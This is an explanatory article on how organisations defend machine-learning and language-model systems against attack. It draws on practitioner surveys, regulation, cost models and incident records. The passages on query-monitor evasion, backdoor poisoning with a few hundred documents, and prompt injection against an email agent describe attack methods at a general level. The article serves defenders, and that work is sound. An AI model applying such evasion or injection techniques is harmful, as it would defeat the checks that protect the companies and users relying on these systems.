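The rows do not add up to 100%, because some overlap and a quarter of respondents left at least one question unanswered. About 35% described a system open to a black-box evasion attack, compared with 4% for a white-box one. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries and about 16% set no limit, while few allowed the 100 to 1,000 that many published black-box attacks need. A company with no limit can add one without hiring a specialist.

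Other answers in Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey suggest where companies do need expert help. Nearly half of respondents further trained models that others had built, so they would benefit from a reliable way to check those models for backdoors. Researchers have yet to demonstrate one on large commercial models. More than a third of respondents needed results in real time, so they would need an expert to find a faster alternative to defences such as randomised smoothing.

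The researchers found no significant link between a respondent's knowledge of AI security and the access outsiders had. They conclude that security is not a main influence on decisions about access and that regulation is needed. The data do not support conclusions this strong, because the respondents may not have made those decisions and the statistical threshold was so strict that the test could have missed a moderate effect. Respondents also reported only the access they knew about. As in the earlier survey, they were volunteers, so the stated margin of error of about 6% does not account for any differences between them and other practitioners.

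*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, so its evidence may be older than its publication date suggests. Five of the professionals had encountered security weaknesses in machine learning projects. Seven actively kept up with security news, mainly through social media, much as some of Mink's participants had.

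Kakkad and colleagues report that people with a background in security worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is plausible, but 12 people are too few to establish it. The team tested six such links, and three were significant at the usual threshold. After a standard correction for six comparisons, only one remains significant, and it concerns privacy rather than security.

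### A review process is not a tested defence

Most of these studies were done before many companies began building products on language models. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Choosing a hosted language model and setting its permissions takes less knowledge of machine learning and more of ordinary security. The older studies may therefore overstate the shortage of expertise in teams that use hosted models. Or they may understate it, because people with no training in either field can now build an AI product.

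Newer surveys cover far more organisations, but their questions are broader. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), used a sample meant to represent UK businesses of all sizes. Between August and December 2025, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had practices or processes to manage its security risks, which is only about 7% of all businesses. However, the 31% includes companies that were still considering AI and had nothing to protect yet.

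The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that a much higher share of organisations, 64%, had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. This comprised 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so once. The respondents were executives, academics and leaders in cybersecurity, whose organisations probably pay more attention to the subject than the average British business. The question was also different, so the gap between the British figure of 24% and the Forum's 64% does not show that Britain is behind.

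The figure had been 37% a year earlier, in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025). That survey had 321 qualified respondents and the later one had 804, so random variation is too small to explain the rise of 27 percentage points. A change in who answered could explain part of it, since the earlier survey drew responses from 57 countries and the later one from 99. More organisations probably do have a process now, but the increase may be smaller than 27 points.

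In neither survey does a "yes" mean that the organisation has tested a defence. An assessment might consist of two weeks of adaptive attacks, or of an employee reading a supplier's security questionnaire. The older studies vary in the same way:

| Source | Reported figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 64% assess AI tools before deployment | What the assessment involves |
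| DSIT | 24% of businesses interested in AI have practices to manage its risks | Whether these include a technical defence |
| Kumar and colleagues | 3 of 25 organisations secure their machine learning systems | How they do it |
| Mink and colleagues | 1 of 21 practitioners had implemented a defence | How well it worked |

The last row is the closest to a count of defences in use, but it comes from one of the smallest samples. A large survey could get a more useful answer by asking organisations whether anyone had attacked their finished system in the past year with its defences switched on, and what attack success rate they had measured. An organisation that only had a policy could not answer the second question.

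The World Economic Forum reports that 54% of organisations see a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for cybersecurity, for example to detect phishing. This figure does not measure the shortage of people who can protect AI models from attack, since a company may have either kind of expertise without the other.

Many businesses also have gaps in more basic security work. DSIT found that 30% had assessed their cybersecurity risks in any form, and 15% had reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Supplier reviews matter for AI because so many companies depend on a supplier's model. Large businesses are better placed to ask a model's developer for test results, since 48% of them reviewed their immediate suppliers.

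### What do contracts and regulations demand?

Mink's participants learned what clients and authorities required of them, so a requirement to test could have more effect than another research paper. Buyers of ordinary software already make such demands. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that companies supplying software to US government bodies had to red-team critical security applications.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk AI systems and explicitly mentions poisoning and evasion. Grosse and colleagues, discussing the text as it stood in early 2024, note that it requires measures against these attacks only "where appropriate". They consider this qualification crucial because their survey shows that an attack possible on one system may be impossible on another.

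The qualification is sensible, but applying it takes expertise that many organisations lack. The participant who thought adversarial examples required a break-in could have decided in good faith that no measures were appropriate. A company could reduce this risk by having someone outside the project check the decision, starting with a list of who can send inputs to the model and who can add to its training data.

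Grosse and colleagues also read the Act as requiring companies to assess how vulnerable their systems are. A company might try to meet this requirement with a static test, so a regulator or customer who wants stronger evidence has to ask for an adaptive test and specify what the testers may know about the defence and how many attempts they get.

Existing security standards could also prompt organisations to consider attacks on AI. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, organisations evaluate how likely each threat is and how much harm it could do. Grosse and colleagues (2022) suggest that auditors assess attacks on AI in the same way, considering specific consequences such as financial loss or a leak of business information. This would at least make somebody responsible for the issue, unlike in most of the companies that Mink's participants described.

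Voluntary guidance reaches only some businesses. When DSIT asked British businesses where they looked for information on cybersecurity, only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's specialist body. When prompted, 22% recognised the government's code of practice on software security, which is not specific to AI. But the share of large businesses certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for basic security, rose from 21% to 35% in a year.

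Counting certificates can also understate how many businesses have security controls. Across businesses of all sizes, 5% held a Cyber Essentials certificate, but 24% reported having all the technical controls it covers. Counting holders of a future AI security certificate might likewise understate how many companies have defences.

### How could organisations build the expertise?

Ordinary software security offers a precedent. In 2001 the CodeRed computer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. According to Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft stopped all new development for two months in early 2002 and paired its developers with security experts to fix known flaws. This grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding weaknesses before a product reaches customers, and 122 organisations had adopted some form of it by the time of their study.

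The number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Much else changed between those versions, so the practices may not explain the whole decrease. The practices gave developers checklists, automatic checks and someone to ask, rather than requiring every developer to become a security specialist.

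In 2020 Kumar and colleagues found that machine learning lacked most of the security support available for traditional software. They called for a shared catalogue of attacks, examples of secure and insecure code, and automatic attack tests that run whenever developers change a model. They also called for records that would let investigators reconstruct an attack, and plans for responding when one succeeds. Security staff at the organisations they interviewed did not know what to expect from an attack on a model. One engineer did not expect a perfect defence but wanted to know the worst possible outcome, which a company can begin to work out without specialised software.

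Mink and colleagues recommend that companies appoint people within machine learning teams to promote security. This would cost far less than the team of specialists that the defence contractor had in mind, and would directly address the separation between departments. An appointee could find out who has access to a model, set query limits and make sure someone is responsible for security. They probably could not carry out a serious adaptive test, so a company with a valuable target would still have to hire outside testers or use AI agents.

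Training could help too, though the evidence is slight. Kakkad and colleagues had 15 students try two 15-minute exercises modelled on security competitions. In one, students learned how poisoning works by feeding a bakery's chatbot misleading messages until it confused one product with another. Afterwards, more of them believed that machine learning and security were connected. But the students were already security enthusiasts, and the study measured their opinions, not their skills. The exercise also taught them how to attack the chatbot but not how to protect it. The same imbalance left Mink's university-trained participants able to name a threat but not to describe a defence.

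## When is ordinary security enough?

Ordinary security is probably enough when outsiders cannot reach a model or its training data. It is rarely enough by itself when a language model reads messages from strangers and can act on them. Ordinary security here means measures that leave the model unchanged, such as access controls, query limits, audits and human approval. Specialised defences either make the model harder to fool or try to detect adversarial inputs. There is fairly good evidence that few attackers use the optimised attacks common in research papers, but simple attacks have caused large losses.

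### Why many security teams put other threats first

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022), written partly by staff at Meta and the antivirus company Norton, argues that attackers usually beat machine learning systems with simple tactics. Companies can therefore reasonably deal with common threats before sophisticated ones.

Their first case study describes how Facebook fights spam. A spammer has to get past four layers of checks:

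1. Automation: is a program making the request? This layer stops people from sending many test inputs quickly, as most black-box attacks require.
2. Access: is the account genuine, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer's, for example by posting unusually fast?
4. Application: does the content itself break the rules? Research papers usually attack only this kind of classifier.

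Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times, so attacks are hard to improve by trial and error. But few companies could build a system like this, and the case study describes its design without showing how much spam each layer stops.

The second case study, the search for evasive phishing pages mentioned in the first section, found 100 pages using simple tricks among those that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. The most common trick, used on 25 pages, was to change the style of a company's name. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule out gradient methods just by looking at a page.

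More seriously, the sample would miss optimised attacks that worked well, because the detector would rate those pages as safe with high confidence and they would never reach the uncertain pile. The study shows that attackers use simple tricks, but it gives little evidence of how many use better ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams evaded all seven with every page. The winners used only 320 queries, but two experts had worked on the problem over 42 days. Third place went to one person, who used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Knowledge of web pages mattered more than the number of queries, so query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

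Research has concentrated on other problems. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% used images, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% experimented on real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that criminals spend more on building tools that produce many varied attacks with no obvious common features than on optimisation. He asked "why prioritize this one?" about adversarial examples, since plenty of ordinary attacks already got past detection.

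### How common would attacks have to be?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) base their case on costs in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one that makes more mistakes on harmless inputs. To favour the robust model, they assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks cause the robust one no extra errors. They also leave out the cost of training at first.

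Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *k* the harm from a successful attack divided by the harm from an ordinary error. The robust model is worth having if the accuracy it gives up is less than

*z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)*

This follows from the paper's first equation; its simplified version for errors that are not equally harmful leaves out a term. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, *k* is 1 and the limit on lost accuracy is *p × A*. If the undefended model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate, and few robust models lose so little accuracy.

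The conclusion changes if attacks do more harm. When a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the robust model in the same example could lose up to 48 percentage points and still be the better choice. If attacks then fell to one input in 10,000, the limit would return to about 0.9 points. The formula therefore can't show that most companies should avoid robust models without rough estimates of how often attacks occur and how much harm they do.

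Robust models also take more computation to train, which strengthens the case against them. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much as ordinary training, but the increase depends heavily on the method. The five-step method described earlier takes roughly six times as much.

They also rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge, and count only black-box evasion and evasion with partial knowledge of the model as realistic threats that call for a robust model. They consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For instance, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could change the written diagnosis instead. The version that Raff and colleagues published in 2025 adds that the ratings are for an average company and may be wrong for a particular one.

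The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and their rating for poisoning looks doubtful. They put the likelihood of poisoning near zero, partly because an attacker who must alter a lot of data would do better to try something else. Souly and colleagues have since planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and Carlini and colleagues found that control of some web images would have cost $60 a year. Neither result shows that criminals are poisoning models, but the difficulty of altering enough data is no longer a good reason to dismiss the threat for models trained on public web pages.

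### What can a company do instead?

Raff and colleagues propose several measures that don't require changing the model. A company can digitally sign each training example together with its label, so that it can detect any later change, and restore an earlier copy if someone tampers with the data. It can ask users to register with a credit card, add rules written by people, or have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they check 300 decisions and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs, provided the experts would recognise one.

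Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, draw on an evaluation of Microsoft systems with millions of users. With full access to these systems, they concluded that the adversarial examples most researchers study were not a significant concern in practice. Weaknesses often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next would process material it was never meant to handle, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

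Even with full knowledge of the software and models, the team rarely succeeded on the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest locking users out after several suspicious inputs and having models check one another. They found it easier to put separate defences around a model than to retrain it. In some systems, engineers had to keep an old model running until its replacement had processed enough data, so a known weakness could remain for a long time.

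Each of these measures has its own weaknesses:

| Measure | What it makes harder | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signing training data | Altering examples after collection | The data may already contain poison when the company signs them |
| Requiring a verified account | Anonymous probing | Attackers can steal accounts or open several |
| Returning a decision without a score | Improving an attack step by step | Some attacks need only the decision |
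| Retraining regularly | Reusing an old attack | The attack may also fool the new model |
| Auditing random decisions | Staying unnoticed | A small sample can miss rare attacks |
| Having models check each other | Getting through by fooling one model | The same input may fool both |

Evtimov and colleagues don't name the product or report how much any measure reduced attacks. They also say simple attacks are just as hard to defend against as adversarial examples, so a company can't assume the substitutes will be easy to get right.

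Eykholt and colleagues tested one substitute, query monitoring. An attacker who develops an adversarial example through a company's own service has to send many slightly different versions of the same input. The detector, Blacklight, computed a fingerprint for each query and raised an alarm if the fingerprint matched that of any of the previous 50 queries. Without monitoring, a black-box attack on a classifier of small photographs succeeded in all 100 trials. With monitoring, it succeeded in 24 before the detector raised an alarm. With both monitoring and adversarial training, it succeeded in 13. The combination worked better than monitoring alone, which is a reason not to treat either defence simply as a replacement for the other.

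The query monitor Blacklight raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary photographs and voice recordings. But attackers who knew roughly how many queries it stored could succeed nearly every time by sending enough harmless queries between their attack queries. They could also train a copy of the model with harmless queries, then develop the attack offline. Monitoring mainly slows attackers down, which helps only if someone responds to the alarms.

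### Are the published attacks realistic?

Eykholt and colleagues also complain that reviewers demand nearly perfect defences but accept attacks that depend on generous assumptions. In a 2023 paper they examined, a hospital employee looks at a patient's records without permission and makes other requests to hide this from a monitoring model. The paper assumes the employee knows the model's parameters and at least 30% of the hospital's record requests, or about 24,700 in a week. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Anyone who could see the rest would probably work in IT and could bypass the model.

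Even with perfect knowledge of that 30%, the employee managed to cover up only 25% of the time, compared with 100% for someone who knew every request. For a hospital, tighter control over who can see the logs would be a better first investment than a robust model. This is a persuasive criticism of one paper, but it doesn't apply when the attacker can easily get what the attack requires, as with Gmail, which ran a model anyone could download.

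Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues argue that an adversarial example was the attacker's better option against Gmail, because misrouting a file took less work than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. Their one successful delivery was a demonstration, not a real attack, but it shows that a company can't rely on attackers always finding a simpler method, especially if its security uses a public model.

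Raff and colleagues accept a version of this point. As a company improves its ordinary security, an attack on the model may become the easiest one left, so they recommend planning for robustness in the long term. Attacks are also getting easier. When Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2022, an optimised attack usually took an expert's time. The agents in *Claudini* have since produced better attack programs by combining and tuning published ones, so some attacks that were not worth the effort in 2022 may be now.

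### Prompt injection needs no mathematics

The lack of gradient attacks is weak evidence about the risk to language models. A prompt injection is both a simple tactic and an adversarial example, since the attacker only has to write a sentence that the model follows. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that all large language models are vulnerable to prompt injection and jailbreaks, which they call the new face of evasion attacks.

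Attackers also need less access. They may only need to email one of the company's employees, without opening an account. Query limits do little to stop a single email that works, and a company can't ban strangers from writing to it. Of the usual substitutes, restricting what the model can do and requiring approval for risky actions are much more useful here.

A company may also fail to notice attacks. None of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. Grosse and colleagues concluded from their 2022 survey that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones, and that monitoring might help. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the first depends on what respondents had noticed, and the survey came before most companies used language models.

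### What the record of incidents contains

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These are specialist terms, and a news report about someone fooling a face scanner might use neither, so the low counts are only weak evidence that attacks were rare.

The non-profit organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Its autumn 2025 release had 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and introduced labels for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The labels are useful for setting priorities, but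 they don't measure how often attackers use a technique, because a single incident is enough for it to qualify as "realized".

A label may also describe only one step of an attack. In its July 2026 data, MITRE ATLAS (2026) gives the label "realized" to the general technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as software and model parameters. An attacker can do this without fooling a model.

Not all of the case studies are incidents. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes one in which the red team of iProov, a biometrics company, used a deepfake in a test environment to get past the checks that remote services use to confirm a customer's identity. This is evidence that the attack can work rather than a record of fraud, and it comes from a company that sells face verification.

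The best figures for 2026 from outside the security industry also come from MITRE. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project ending in April added more than 20 case studies and 45 techniques, with help from companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike. They do not separate real attacks from demonstrations, and some of the additions may already be among the 33. The growth could reflect more attacks, more interest in reporting them, or both. There seems to be no independent estimate for 2026 of the share of organisations attacked, or of how often prompt injection succeeds outside tests.

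Two older incidents give a better idea of what real attackers have done. In the first, someone made many altered copies of a piece of ransomware and uploaded them to VirusTotal. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee became suspicious partly because all the copies had the same compile time. MITRE's case record, *added VirusTotal case-study*, reports that most of the files would not run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as that family of ransomware.

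This real-world poisoning affected what commercial detectors treated as malware. The attacker used an existing program that rewrites code and did not need to calculate how the models would respond. Before adding the files to the training data, vendors could have caught many of them by checking whether they ran. The case shows that outsiders could corrupt shared data, but neither record gives the attacker's motive or any financial loss, so it is unclear whether the attack was profitable.

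The second incident was a fraud against a face recognition service at the Shanghai tax office. Ant Group's security team reported the case, though the system was not its own. Two people bought high-resolution photographs and personal information, then used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. They fed the animated faces into the service through a phone modified to bypass its camera, and used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

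AVID reports that the pair collected $77 million, but the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives $76.2 million as the value of the invoices, which could be much more than they earned. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that they operated for less than two years before they were prosecuted.

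Both sides of the argument can cite this case. Eykholt and colleagues describe it as closer to brute force than to a typical adversarial attack, which supports the view that attackers prefer simple methods. Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes would probably not have helped, because the pictures looked like real faces. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, which would have made the fraud much harder. But the officials who relied on face recognition had left a valuable system exposed to a simple attack, so the method's simplicity did not make the risk low.

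Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known cases, including this one, and found ordinary measures sufficient for most. They left out cases that involved only human effort, such as Tay, so we can't tell from their selection how much harm simple attacks do. Robust models appeared most useful after a model had leaked, or when customers received a copy they could take apart. The Cylance antivirus product was an example of the second situation, and Raff and colleagues considered a robust model one of the few workable remedies for it.

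### A sales forecaster and an email agent

The evidence suggests that a company should start with five questions:

| Question | Ordinary security may be enough | A specialised defence may be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send inputs? | A few known staff | Customers or strangers |
| Who can add training data? | Known staff and suppliers | The public |
| Can attackers get a copy of the model? | No | Yes, because it is public, sold to users or leaked |
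| What happens after a mistake? | Someone can notice and reverse it | The system acts at once and the harm is hard to undo |
| What would an attacker gain? | Little | Money, secrets or access to other systems |

A retailer might use its own sales records to make 10,000 forecasts a month, of which 90% are accurate enough for ordering stock. If a robust model lowered that to 88%, the retailer would get 200 more bad forecasts a month. If all bad forecasts were equally costly, attackers would have to corrupt about 220 forecasts a month before the robust model became worthwhile. Outsiders can't send inputs to the model, and a dishonest employee could more easily change the orders directly.

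This retailer should spend its money on access controls, backups of its sales records and a limit on the size of automatic orders. A manager can review any forecast that differs greatly from last year's sales. The retailer should reconsider this decision if it begins to train its model on online reviews or on figures from independent sellers, who might profit from distorting the forecasts.

Suppose a firm's agent reads 10,000 outside emails a day and can search company files and send replies. If one email in 10,000 contains a prompt injection, the agent receives 365 a year. At a success rate of 3%, similar to some figures developers report, about 11 would succeed. The number could be much higher, because attackers can send more copies of whatever works. Even 11 may be too many if one could make the agent send out a confidential contract.

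The firm should first restrict the agent's permissions. If rules on the agent's actions stopped five attacks in six, as Progent did in a small test, about two attacks a year would still succeed. The firm can't remove every permission, because an agent that answers email must read some files and write to people outside the firm. So the firm also needs a model that its developer has trained to resist injection, and it may want a detector.

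A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 harmless emails a day if it checked them all. If it ran only before risky actions, such as sending a file to a new address, and the agent attempted 200 of these a day, it would raise about two false alarms, which an employee could review in a few minutes. The firm should then have testers attack the whole system with these defences switched on. If the attacks still succeed too often, the agent can write drafts for an employee to check and send.
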